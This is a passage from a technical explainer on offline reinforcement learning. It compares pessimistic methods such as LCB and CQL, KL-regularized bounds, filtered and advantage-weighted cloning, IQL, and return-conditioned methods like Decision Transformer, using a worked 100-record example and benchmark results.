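$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N}$$

where $S$ is the number of states. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms. With ten states and 10,000 records, it gives:

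| $C^*$ | Order of the loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 1.1 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.033 |
| 11 | 0.101 |

At $C^* = 1$ only the second term remains, and the loss shrinks as $1/N$, the rate that behaviour cloning achieves on expert data. As $C^*$ grows, the first term dominates and the loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, so halving it takes four times as much data instead of twice as much. No algorithm can do substantially better at any value of $C^*$, and the LCB rule achieves these rates without knowing $C^*$ in advance. For tasks with many steps, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove the $1/N$ rate for nearly expert data and the $1/\sqrt N$ rate for more mixed data. They conjecture that the LCB rule is also optimal between these two cases.

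The exception is a task with only one state, known as a multi-armed bandit. If the best action makes up most of the data, picking the most frequent action beats the LCB rule. For example, when each of 100 records has an 80 per cent chance of containing the best action, the chance that the best action is not the most frequent is at most about two in ten billion. Picking the most frequent action fails completely if the best action is in the minority, and no single setting of the LCB penalty is optimal in both cases.

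With more states, the advantage of copying disappears. Even when $C^*$ is below 2, the most frequent action can be wrong in some states, and more data won't correct this. Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a case in which the loss from copying never falls below $C^* - 1$, however large the dataset.

Choosing the action with the highest average recorded reward is no safer. They also describe bandits with at least 500 records, over 90 per cent of them for the best action, in which this method loses nearly 0.3 in reward on average because a rarely tried action looks good by luck.

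### CQL: pessimism without counting

A robot almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so a program cannot count records as the LCB rule requires. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build the pessimism into the training of the Q-network. Their method, CQL, minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\underbrace{\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}_{\text{push down}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]}_{\text{push up}}\Big] + \underbrace{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a,s'}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]}_{\text{fit the Bellman targets}}$$

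The first term is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it lowers the highest value estimates most strongly. The second raises the values of recorded actions. The third is ordinary Q-learning, with $y$ as the Bellman target. The weight $\alpha$ sets how strong the pessimism is. An untried action appears only in the first term, so only the network's tendency to give similar actions similar values counteracts the lowering of its value.

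For recorded actions in a plain table, the three terms balance when

$$Q(a) = \hat r(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{p(a)}{\pi_\beta(a)} - 1\right)$$

where $p(a)$ is proportional to $e^{Q(a)}$. An action loses value if the current estimates favour it more than the data do, and gains value otherwise. In the 100-record example with $\alpha = 0.05$, the values settle at 0.23 for A, 0.42 for B and −0.14 for C, while D keeps falling. CQL therefore chooses B. With $\alpha = 0.1$, A narrowly overtakes B, and with $\alpha = 0.01$ the lucky action C comes out on top.

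### What CQL's lower bound guarantees

If the objective contained only the first and third terms, a large enough $\alpha$ would put every Q-value below its true value. With the second term, some Q-values can be too high, as in the example, where A's estimate is 0.23 and its true value is 0.2. Kumar and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for CQL. If $\alpha$ is large enough and the policy changes slowly during training, the average estimated value of the actions the policy takes is below the policy's true value. The policy's actual return should then be at least as high as predicted, but it may still be low.

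The table shows the predicted return minus the actual return on data from the simulated hopping robot, so a negative number means that the method underestimated the return. The last column is for BEAR, the policy-constraint method based on matching the support.

| Dataset | CQL | CQL without the push-up term | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-expert | −43 | −151 | 66 |
| hopper-mixed | −11 | −23 | 1,399 |
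| hopper-medium | −7 | −157 | 4 |

A common defence against overestimation is to train several Q-networks separately and take the lowest estimate. Even with up to 20 networks, this gave predictions that were thousands to trillions too high. BEAR keeps the policy near the data but does not otherwise correct the Q-values.

In one respect CQL is closer to a policy constraint than to the LCB rule. Kumar and colleagues show that, in the version where the push-down term follows the policy's own actions, maximising CQL's values is the same as maximising the return estimated from the data minus a penalty for leaving the behaviour policy:

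$$D_{\text{CQL}}(\pi,\pi_\beta) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

This penalty depends on how common an action is, as reverse KL does, but it rises much faster for rare actions. The penalty for always choosing A is 0.11 under either measure. For always choosing B it is 10.1, compared with 2.41 under reverse KL, and for always choosing C it is 99, compared with 4.61, which is why CQL protects better against C. But the penalty doesn't shrink as the dataset grows unless the programmer lowers $\alpha$. Kumar and colleagues' theory allows $\alpha$ to be lowered, since the value needed for the lower bound falls as data accumulate.

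### When CQL becomes too pessimistic

In the example, CQL is already too pessimistic at $\alpha = 0.1$, because it passes over B despite its nine good records. Shimizu, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning*, trace the problem to the push-down term, which lowers the estimated value of every action the policy favours, even those that the data cover well. The term also treats an untried action close to a recorded one much like an action far from any record. Neural networks are usually reliable at filling gaps between nearby examples and unreliable far from them, so penalising the untried action close to a recorded one may be unnecessary.

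SCQ, a method by Shimizu and colleagues, lowers the estimated value of an action only if the action is far enough from the recorded ones. In practice, it runs each action that the policy proposes through a generative model trained on the dataset, and treats the action as untried if the model reproduces it poorly. Shimizu and colleagues prove that, in problems with linear structure, for any penalty strength in CQL there is a setting of SCQ whose estimates are at least as high as CQL's but still below the true values. The proof assumes that the network is accurate near the data, and it doesn't provide a way to find that setting.

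*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* introduces CPQL, which keeps the conservative penalty but replaces the one-step Bellman target with one that uses several consecutive recorded rewards. The resulting values are closer to those of the behaviour policy, whose actions the data cover. This reduces the excess pessimism and guarantees performance at least as good as the behaviour policy's. It also brings back some of the pull towards the recorded behaviour, this time through the values.

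### Is pessimism always the best rule?

The results so far might suggest that pessimism is simply the right way to use a fixed dataset. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, show that this depends on how one compares the rules. They study one-state problems and a family of rules that choose the action with the highest value of

$$\hat r(a) + \frac{b}{\sqrt{n(a)}}$$

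A negative $b$ gives the LCB rule, zero gives the greedy rule, which picks the action with the highest average, and a positive $b$ gives an optimistic rule that favours actions with few records. For fixed counts, all three have the best possible worst-case loss, up to a logarithmic factor, as long as $b$ is not too large in magnitude. This is because the worst case includes problems in which the best action has the fewest records, and no rule can do well on those problems.

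The rules behave very differently on particular problems. Pessimism works if at least one good action has many records. Optimism works if all the bad actions have many records, because it then chooses something else. If D in the 100-record example were truly worth 0.9, the optimistic rule would find it, but pessimism never would. Xiao and colleagues confirmed both patterns in simulations with 100 actions. They also prove that any rule that does well on one problem will do arbitrarily worse than the best rule on another.

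They do find two arguments for pessimism. Suppose half of the actions, chosen at random, have unlimited records and the others have one record each. The LCB rule then has a lower guaranteed loss than the optimistic rule in at least 83 per cent of cases with four actions, and in over 99 per cent with ten. To do better, the optimistic rule needs the data to cover every bad action and miss the good ones, which becomes unlikely as the number of actions grows. They also judge each rule's loss relative to how hard it is to predict the value of the best action. By that standard the LCB rule is nearly optimal, while the other two can be arbitrarily bad.

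The disagreement with Jin and colleagues is therefore about which problems matter when judging a method. Their guarantee, like that of Rashidinejad and colleagues, is strong when the data cover the optimal policy well. Good coverage is a reasonable assumption for hospital records, since doctors try to choose good treatments. It is less reasonable for data from a machine that acted at random or avoided the best options. With such data, a pessimistic learner may choose a poor action because it is well documented.

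### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that the data can matter more than the rewards. They replaced the true rewards in standard benchmark datasets with wrong ones, such as zero at every step or the negative of the true reward. On many of the datasets, offline algorithms still learned policies that performed well by the true reward. The researchers attribute this to pessimism combined with biases in how people collect data.

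Suppose a hopping robot's recordings stop when it falls, and its true reward is between 0 and 1 per step, averaging 0.6 for steady hopping. If the sign of the reward is reversed, hopping earns −0.6 per step, or −60 in total with a discount factor of 0.99. The data contain nothing about what follows a fall, so a fully pessimistic learner assumes the lowest possible reward of −1 per step, or −100 in total. Staying upright therefore has the higher value even though the rewards now penalize hopping. The bias comes from the recordings, because the long ones are those in which the robot hopped well.

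This mechanism depends on how the program treats the end of a recording. If the program counts a fall as a harmless end worth 0, the reversed rewards make falling the best option. The mechanism also depends on the data favouring good behaviour. If every reward in the 100-record example is zero, only the penalties differ, and the LCB rule chooses A because A has the most records. Pessimism then amounts to copying the most common action, which earns 0.2. If the 90 records had been of B instead, it would have earned 0.6 without any useful reward information.

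A high benchmark score on a dataset with this kind of bias does not show that the algorithm learned from the rewards, unless the same algorithm scores lower when trained with different rewards.

### Faster rates with a KL penalty

A learner can also combine a KL penalty with pessimism. In 2026, researchers extended the theory of this combination to tasks with many steps. The learner maximises its total reward minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL from a fixed reference policy, which is often the policy that collected the data. Developers use the same objective to fine-tune language models.

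The penalty can reduce the amount of data needed to learn a good policy. Without it, a small error in the values can switch the policy from one action to another, and the loss is roughly proportional to the error. The penalty makes the same error shift the action probabilities only slightly, and because the objective is flat at its peak, the loss is then proportional to the square of the error. Value errors shrink as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of records, so the loss with the penalty shrinks as $1/N$. Ignoring constants, reducing the loss to 0.01 takes around 100 records instead of 10,000.

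*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) proves this rate for a Q-learning algorithm without pessimism, provided that the data cover the best policy under the penalty. But the bound contains the factor $e^{H(H+1)/\beta}$, which is about ten trillion for five steps and $\beta = 1$. The paper also shows that adding pessimism removes this factor without changing the rate, which makes the guarantee far more useful.

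Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, gives a lower limit on the number of records that any method needs for a loss of $\epsilon$ in the hardest cases:

$$\frac{K C H^3}{\epsilon\,\max\{\epsilon,\beta\}}$$

In this formula $K$ is the number of state–action pairs, $H$ is now $1/(1-\gamma)$, and $C$ is the same coverage ratio as before but for the best policy under the penalty. The limit omits a constant factor and applies when $C$ is at least 4 and $\epsilon$ is small. A pessimistic algorithm reaches this limit, up to logarithmic factors, when the program draws its records independently and $\beta$ is at least $1.4H$.

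That is a strong penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy under it can make an action at most about twice as likely as the reference policy does. In the 100-record example, with the data frequencies as the reference, $H = 1$ and $\beta = 1.4$, this policy chooses B only 12 per cent of the time and earns 0.248, barely more than cloning's 0.237. At $\beta = 0.1$ it earns 0.54. The fast rates measure how quickly a learner approaches the best policy under the penalty, and that policy may itself be close to a copy of the data.

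Pessimism becomes important again when the penalty is weak. Liu constructs cases where the data cover the best policy well but one state has many rarely tried actions. Among so many actions, some will have had lucky rewards, so an algorithm that trusts the recorded averages can lose a constant fraction of the highest possible return. The pessimistic algorithm avoids this loss.

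## How do filtering and weighting make a policy favour high-reward data?

Filtering and weighting both train a policy to copy recorded actions, as behaviour cloning does, except that some records count more than others and some may not count at all.

### Keeping only the best records

Filtered behaviour cloning ranks the recorded trajectories by return and clones only the top share. In the 100-record example, suppose that each record's reward equals the recorded average for its action. The top 10 per cent then contains C's one record and all nine of B's. A policy cloned from those ten records earns $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.57$, compared with 0.237 for cloning everything. If the filter keeps only the top 1 per cent, only C's lucky record remains, and the policy earns 0.3.

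Filtering helps only if the data vary in quality. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, compare cloning all the data with cloning only the top 10 per cent of trajectories on D4RL. Filtering raised the score from 18.1 to 75.9 on hopper-medium-replay, where the data are mixed. It made almost no difference on the more uniform halfcheetah-medium, where the score was 42.6 without filtering and 42.5 with it.

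Filtering whole trajectories by return discards good actions if the trajectory later goes wrong. It can also favour a trajectory that began in an easy position over a more skilful one that began in a hard position. *BAIL* (2019) filters individual steps instead. It trains a network to estimate an upper envelope, roughly the best return in the data from each state, and keeps a recorded action if the return that followed came close enough to the envelope.

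### Deriving the exponential weights

A filter treats a record just above the threshold like the best one and ignores a record just below it. Weighting is more gradual, and the usual weights follow from a policy constraint. In each state, the learner maximises the expected value minus a reverse-KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}$$

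The probabilities must sum to 1, so the derivation adds a Lagrange multiplier $\nu$ for that condition. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(a|s)$ to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)} + 1\right) - \nu = 0$$

Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_\beta(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

where $Z(s)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see that this is the maximum, it helps to rewrite the objective. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, shows that for any policy $\pi$ it equals $\beta \log Z(s)$ minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL from $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

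Researchers usually call $\beta$ the temperature. At a very high temperature, every exponential is close to 1 and, as *CAWR* (2025) notes, the method becomes behaviour cloning. As the temperature approaches zero, the policy settles on the recorded action with the highest value, but D remains ruled out at any temperature.

With the recorded averages as Q-values, the 100-record example gives:

| Temperature | Probability of B | Probability of C | True average reward |
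|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (cloning) | 9% | 1% | 0.237 |
| 1 | 13% | 2% | 0.253 |
| 0.2 | 32% | 26% | 0.352 |
| 0.15 | 30% | 49% | 0.370 |
| 0.1 | 14% | 84% | 0.339 |
| Near zero | 0% | 100% | 0.300 |

Lowering the temperature helps at first, because probability moves from A to B, and then hurts as probability concentrates on C. No temperature yields more than about 0.37, compared with 0.57 from keeping the top 10 per cent. The filter gives C's record the same weight as each of B's, whereas the exponential gives it many times more. With the true averages as Q-values, a temperature of 0.1 yields the 0.54 given earlier, so the formula itself is not at fault.

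### Fitting the policy: reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression

A table could store $\pi^*$ directly, but a neural network has to be fitted to it. The usual way is to minimise the forward KL from $\pi^*$ to the network's policy. An average over actions drawn from $\pi^*$ is the same as a weighted average over recorded actions, so the fit becomes behaviour cloning with a weight on each record:

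$$\max_\pi \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{A(s_i,a_i)/\beta}\,\log \pi(a_i|s_i)$$

The advantage $A$ can replace $Q$ because subtracting the state's average value $V(s)$ changes every action's weight in that state by the same factor. Implementations usually leave out $Z(s)$ too, which changes how much each state counts in the fit but not which actions the fit favours in that state.

The method therefore uses reverse KL to define the target and forward KL to fit the network to it. *AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) points out that this weighted fit needs only the recorded actions, whereas penalties such as BRAC's need a model of the behaviour policy to compute the probability of each proposed action.

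Reward-weighted regression, the older method of this kind, weights each record by the exponential of its return. In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) first subtract a baseline from the return, which they found crucial to performance. Suppose all returns from one state are close to 10 and all returns from another are close to 0. At a temperature of 1, reward weighting makes each record from the first state count about 22,000 times as much as one from the second, even though the actions taken there were no better. With the baseline, the records count about equally.

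Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) consists of two ordinary regressions. One predicts the return from each state, and the other fits the policy with the weights above. AWR never trains a Q-network or maximises over actions, so it cannot fail on fixed data in the same way as Q-learning.

However, observed returns are a poor guide when outcomes vary. Wang, Novikov and colleagues give an example with two actions in *Critic Regularized Regression* (2020). One is a gamble that gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and accounts for two-thirds of the data. The other is safe and always gives 0.9. A third of all records are therefore winning gambles, each with weight $e^{1/\beta}$, and another third are safe actions, each with the smaller weight $e^{0.9/\beta}$. AWR favours the gamble at every temperature. A filter that keeps the top third of the records does even worse, because it keeps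 only winning gambles.

A learned Q-function would average the gamble's wins and losses and give it a value of 0.5. This is the main reason later methods take their weights from a critic, a network that estimates values. A critic can't average outcomes for C, because C has only one record.

### Getting the weights from a critic: AWAC and CRR

AWAC (advantage-weighted actor-critic) keeps AWR's policy update but estimates Q-values for the current policy with the Bellman update. Its training targets use actions sampled from that policy, so they can still include unrecorded actions, although the weighted fit keeps the policy near the data. Nair and colleagues designed AWAC mainly for robots that start with recorded data and then continue to practise. Without further practice, it scored slightly lower than plain cloning on the walking robots in Kostrikov and colleagues' comparison.

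Critic Regularized Regression (CRR) estimates an action's advantage as its Q-value minus the average Q-value of several actions sampled from the current policy. Wang and colleagues tested three ways to weight actions. The first uses the exponential of the advantage, up to a maximum weight of 20. The second is a binary filter, which copies an action if its advantage is positive and ignores it otherwise. The third and strictest copies an action only if its Q-value is higher than that of every sampled action.

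Which one worked best depended on the difficulty of the task:

| Task | Cloning | Exponential | Binary filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a simulated walker upright | 386 | 797 | 881 | 929 |
| Making a simulated humanoid run | 382 | 586 | 412 | 226 |

On the humanoid task, the binary filter kept only 10 to 12 per cent of the actions and the strict one 2 to 5 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that this left too little data to learn a complicated movement, whereas a few good examples are enough for a simple one. The drawback of exponential weighting is that it copies mediocre actions that the filters would remove. How strongly to favour high-reward data therefore depends partly on how many examples the task requires.

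### Implicit Q-learning

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), the method that Kostrikov and colleagues propose, learns its Q-values without evaluating any unrecorded action. Instead of searching over all possible next actions, as Q-learning does, it trains a second network, $V(s)$, to predict a high value among the actions recorded in states like $s$. It does this with an expectile loss, a lopsided version of squared error:

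$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a) < V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At $\tau = 0.5$, errors in both directions count equally, so $V$ is the average. At $\tau = 0.9$, an action better than $V$ counts nine times as much as a worse one, which pulls $V$ upwards. In the 100-record example, $V$ is 0.244 at $\tau = 0.5$, 0.42 at 0.9, 0.62 at 0.99 and 0.93 at 0.999. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that $V$ approaches the highest value among the recorded actions as $\tau$ approaches 1.

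The Q-network then learns from ordinary squared error:

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')}\Big[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

Both losses use only recorded actions, so the network's estimate for D never enters the training. After learning the values, IQL fits its policy with advantage-weighted regression, which also uses only recorded actions and does not affect the values.

IQL needs two networks because a high Bellman target could come from a good action or from a fortunate next state, and a single network that applied the expectile directly to the targets would favour both. IQL instead uses the squared error to average over next states, then uses the expectile to favour the better actions. A single lucky record can still distort its estimates, as C's does when $\tau$ is close to 1. Kostrikov and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.7 for the walking robots and 0.9 for the mazes, where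 a high setting proved crucial.

### One improvement step or many?

Calculating the weights requires value estimates for some policy. The simplest choice is the behaviour policy, whose Q-values can be learned by using the next recorded action in the Bellman target. One-step policy improvement learns these values and then improves the policy only once. Most other methods repeatedly estimate the new policy's values and improve it again.

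*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) compared one step of policy improvement with continual improvement, using the same code and reverse-KL penalty for both. One step scored 83.3 on hopper-medium and 55.6 on halfcheetah-medium, whereas continual improvement scored 54.2 and 47.4. *You Only Evaluate Once* (Goo and Niekum, 2021) had also found that a method with a single round of evaluation was competitive on part of D4RL.

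Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute the harm partly to evaluating policies that differ from the one that collected the data. They also describe a feedback problem, which they call iterative error exploitation, where errors in the value estimates act like extra rewards hidden in the dataset. Each round of improvement steers the policy towards the positive errors, and nothing corrects them because every round uses the same data.

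In the 100-record example, the average recorded reward is 0.244, so a filter for positive advantage keeps B and C, and the cloned policy earns 0.57. The policy's value estimated from the recorded averages is 0.64, which is higher than B's average. A second round of filtering therefore keeps only C, and the resulting policy earns 0.3.

More rounds of policy improvement help when the behaviour policy is poor. On halfcheetah-random, continual improvement scored 16.3 and one step scored 6.9. The one-step Q-value of an action assumes that the original behaviour resumes afterwards. If that behaviour mostly moved randomly through a maze, even a move in the right direction is assigned almost no value unless the goal is close. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this in a small U-shaped maze with one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. One-step values shrank too quickly with distance from the goal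 and gave a poor policy, while IQL recovered values close to the correct ones.

Their D4RL totals show the same contrast:

| Method | Walking robots (9 datasets) | Four-legged robot in mazes (6 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 466.7 | 100.2 |
| Cloning the top 10% | 666.2 | 134.2 |
| AWAC | 450.7 | 107.7 |
| One-step improvement | 684.6 | 125.3 |
| TD3+BC | 677.4 | 163.8 |
| CQL | 698.5 | 303.6 |
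| IQL | 692.4 | 378.0 |

On the walking-robot tasks, a policy trained on only the highest-reward 10 per cent of the data scored within 5 per cent of the best result. Those datasets contain many nearly optimal trajectories. The datasets for the larger mazes contain few or none, so a learner has to join parts of different trajectories into a route, and neither filtering nor a single improvement step can do that well.

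The effect of the number of steps also depends on their size. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, divided the TD3+BC update into a chain of smaller ones, each anchored to the policy before it. For moderate total step sizes, four small steps averaged 79.9 on nine walking datasets, while one large step averaged 41.9. The moving anchor may not have been responsible, because the average was about the same when they tied the later policies to the first one instead.

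### Where weighted cloning falls short

All the weighted methods above turn values into a policy in a similar way. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) asked whether this step limits their performance. They trained a value function, then derived policies from it by three methods: AWR; a policy gradient with a cloning term (DDPG+BC, which closely resembles TD3+BC); and cloning followed by choosing the highest-valued of several sampled actions. They separately varied the amount of data used for the values and for the policy, tuned each method in each setting, and carried out 15,488 training runs in eight environments.

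DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value-learning method. The exception was a robot-arm task with camera images, where AWR scored 23 and DDPG+BC scored 20. The gap was widest on varied, low-quality data from policies built to explore. With IQL's values, AWR scored 99 and DDPG+BC scored 191 on a simulated walker. Changing how the policy was derived often mattered more than changing how the values were learned.

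Park and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that AWR can only imitate. With continuous actions, its typical output is a weighted average of recorded actions, so it stays within their range. If the recorded forces in some state are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, its typical output cannot exceed 0.5, even if the value keeps rising until the force reaches 0.8. DDPG+BC follows the slope of the Q-function and can go a little beyond the recorded range. This helps when the slope is right, but otherwise the extrapolation problem returns.

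A policy can stay within the range of the recorded actions and still leave their support. If some drivers steer left around an obstacle and others steer right, a policy that can represent only one peak may average the two into an action that no driver took. A network fitted to $\pi^*$ can make this error even though the exact formula for $\pi^*$ rules it out.

At low temperatures, a few records can also dominate training. Effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, measures how many equally weighted records would carry as much information. For the 100-record example, it is 97 at a temperature of 1, 13 at 0.2 and 1.4 at 0.1. Park and colleagues found that AWR with sharp weights overfitted severely on their smallest maze dataset.

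The usual remedy is to cap the weights, as Peng and colleagues did to keep training stable. A cap also limits the influence of luck. In the example, at a temperature of 0.1, Wang and colleagues' cap of 20 raises the reward from 0.339 to 0.49, because B and C then have the same weight per record and B has nine times as many records as C.

The remaining explanation is that AWR's exponential weights are never negative, so AWR can give a bad action little weight but cannot push the policy away from it. This hardly matters in the 100-record example, because all the records share a state and making B more probable makes A less probable. But a robot may visit each exact state only once. A sufficiently flexible network can then reproduce the one action recorded in each state, whether that action's weight is 100 or 0.01, which amounts to plain cloning.

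Park and colleagues conclude that practitioners should always prefer DDPG+BC to weighted cloning. They also found that policies often failed in unfamiliar states, even when they had learned good actions for the recorded ones. In two tasks, expert data with more noise added to the actions generally produced better policies than cleaner data, because the noise led to a wider range of states. Keeping only the highest-return trajectories can remove this variety.

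### What later work changes

The newest studies also find that how a policy uses the values matters, but they don't all favour DDPG+BC. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy by plain cloning and used the critic only when the policy acted, to choose the best of several sampled actions. With IQL's critic, this method had an average success rate of 68.5 per cent over 30 tasks, compared with 47.9 per cent for a policy trained under the critic's guidance. A similar method generally came second in Park and colleagues' study. The cloned policy may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results, since Lin and colleagues used a flow-based one that can represent several distinct ways of acting.

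Lin and colleagues also measured how often each kind of policy left the region containing 95 per cent of a cloned policy's actions. The advantage-weighted policy did so 31.3 per cent of the time, a TD3-style policy 16.8 per cent and a cloned one 6.8 per cent. They interpret this as drift towards unsupported actions, but some of these departures may be intended. An advantage-weighted policy is supposed to concentrate on rare actions that did well, and a rare recorded action can lie outside that region, as C does in the 100-record example.

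Choi and colleagues found a case that favours AWR. With IQL's critic and expert data from two walking robots, a policy trained by AWR kept its high return at a setting where a policy trained with the critic's gradient and a cloning term failed. This result is compatible with that of Park and colleagues, who tuned each method separately, because the same setting lets the policy move further from the data under one method than the other. With expert data, following the critic's gradient can also harm the policy much more than improve it.

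Researchers still choose weighted cloning when they want to avoid relying on a critic's value estimates for actions that aren't in the data. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) uses advantage-weighted regression (AWR) for this reason. It estimates an action's advantage from the rise in value between one recorded state and the next, and acknowledges that this estimate includes any luck in the outcome. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) builds on AWR for real robots.

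Another way to overcome the limits of imitation is to have the policy imitate improved actions instead of the recorded ones. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first searches a small neighbourhood around each recorded action for one with a higher value, then applies weighted cloning to the improved actions. The policy can then choose better actions than any recorded, but only if the critic is accurate for actions near the recorded ones.

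## Can a model imitate everything and still be asked for its best behaviour?

Filtering discards records with low returns, and weighting reduces their influence. Outcome conditioning keeps every record at full weight but gives the policy an extra input, the return $g$ that followed the recorded action. The policy learns which actions came before good results and which came before bad ones, and the user requests a high return when it acts. Training is behaviour cloning with this extra input:

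$$\max_\pi \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i|s_i, g_i)$$

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to derive the policy that this produces with unlimited data and a flexible enough network:

$$\pi(a|s,g) = \pi_\beta(a|s)\,\frac{P(g|s,a)}{P(g|s)}$$

The fraction is how often action $a$ led to return $g$, divided by how often the state led to that return across all actions. As in advantage-weighted regression, the policy is the recorded behaviour multiplied by a weight, but here the user sets the weight after training by choosing $g$.

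In the 100-record example, suppose again that each record's reward equals the recorded average for its action. Requesting a reward of 0.2 then produces action A, requesting 0.6 produces B, and requesting 1.0 produces C, which earns only 0.3. The one model contains all three policies, but requesting the highest reward does not select the best one.

### Decision Transformer and filtered cloning

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known method of this kind. It trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on recorded trajectories. The network reads the latest steps as a sequence with three items per step: the return still to come, the state and the action. It learns to predict each action from the items before it. In use, the sequence starts with a target return, and the program subtracts the reward from the target after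 each step. If the target is 100 and the first step earns 3, the next target is 97.

Chen and colleagues suggest that Decision Transformer needs neither a policy constraint nor pessimism because it has no Q-network to overestimate untried actions. It also doesn't have to pass rewards backwards through many Bellman updates. In one grid game, the agent earns a reward at a door only if it picked up a key two rooms earlier. After training on 10,000 random trajectories, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time and CQL 13.3 per cent. Cloning only the successful trajectories did just as well, at 95.1 per cent.

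That result raises the question of whether requesting a high return is just an indirect way to clone the best trajectories. Chen and colleagues compared the two more widely:

| Data | Decision Transformer | Cloning the top 10% | Cloning everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots (average of 8 datasets) | 56.1 | 56.7 | 39.5 |
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 138.9 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 85.2 |
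| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 6.6 | 17.3 |

On the robot datasets, filtered cloning was as good as Decision Transformer. The last four rows are Atari games, scored so that a professional player gets 100. The researchers used only 500,000 recorded steps per game, and a filter that keeps a tenth of them leaves very little to learn from. Decision Transformer also learns from the weaker trajectories, which still contain information about how the game works. The Atari scores are averages over three seeds, and results vary widely between seeds, but the gaps in Breakout and Pong are large.

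Chen and colleagues point out that finding the best percentage of the data to keep requires trial runs in the environment. Finding the best return to request also requires them.

### RvS: the same idea with a small network

*RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) replaced the transformer with an ordinary network with two hidden layers, whose only inputs were the current state and the requested average reward over the remaining steps. Across 12 datasets of simulated walking robots, RvS scored 54.7, Decision Transformer 57.0 and filtered cloning 56.2. The transformer therefore contributed little on these tasks, though Emmons and colleagues had to choose their network's size and regularisation carefully.

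Emmons and colleagues also checked whether the policy achieves the score a user requests. On a dataset that mixes medium and expert behaviour from a walking robot, requesting a score of 100 produced about 70, while requesting 110 produced about 105. The policy could reproduce either kind of recorded behaviour but nothing in between. They tuned the requested score separately for groups of tasks, and they regard choosing it without trial runs as an open problem.

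A request can specify a desired final state instead of a return. In a simulated kitchen where a robot arm completes several chores, conditioning on reward scored 1.0, far below plain cloning's 51.5. Conditioning on the final state, with every chore done, scored 54.0. This requires the user to know which final state counts as success, whereas most offline methods need only the recorded rewards.

### When luck produces the return

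Conditioning on returns fails when chance affects them. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action and a gamble. Suppose the safe action always returns 0.9, while the gamble returns 1 with a probability of 10 per cent and 0 otherwise, so its mean return is 0.1. Of 1,000 records, 500 are safe actions and 500 are gambles, 50 of which won.

Every record with a return of 1 comes from gambling, so if the user requests a return of 1, the policy gambles every time. It averages 0.1, while plain cloning gets 0.5. More data cannot help, because the safe action never gives a return of 1.

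Requesting a return of 0.9 would fix this example, but in some problems no request works well. Suppose that each action returns either 1 (a win) or 0. The good action wins 90 per cent of the time and appears in 100 records, while the bad action wins 10 per cent of the time and appears in 900, so each has 90 wins. A policy asked for 1 therefore chooses between them evenly and averages 0.5, when always choosing the good action would average 0.9. The only other return in the data is 0, and a policy asked for 0 chooses the bad action almost every time. Filtering for wins has the same problem, because half of the 180 winning records contain the bad action.

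### Conditions for success

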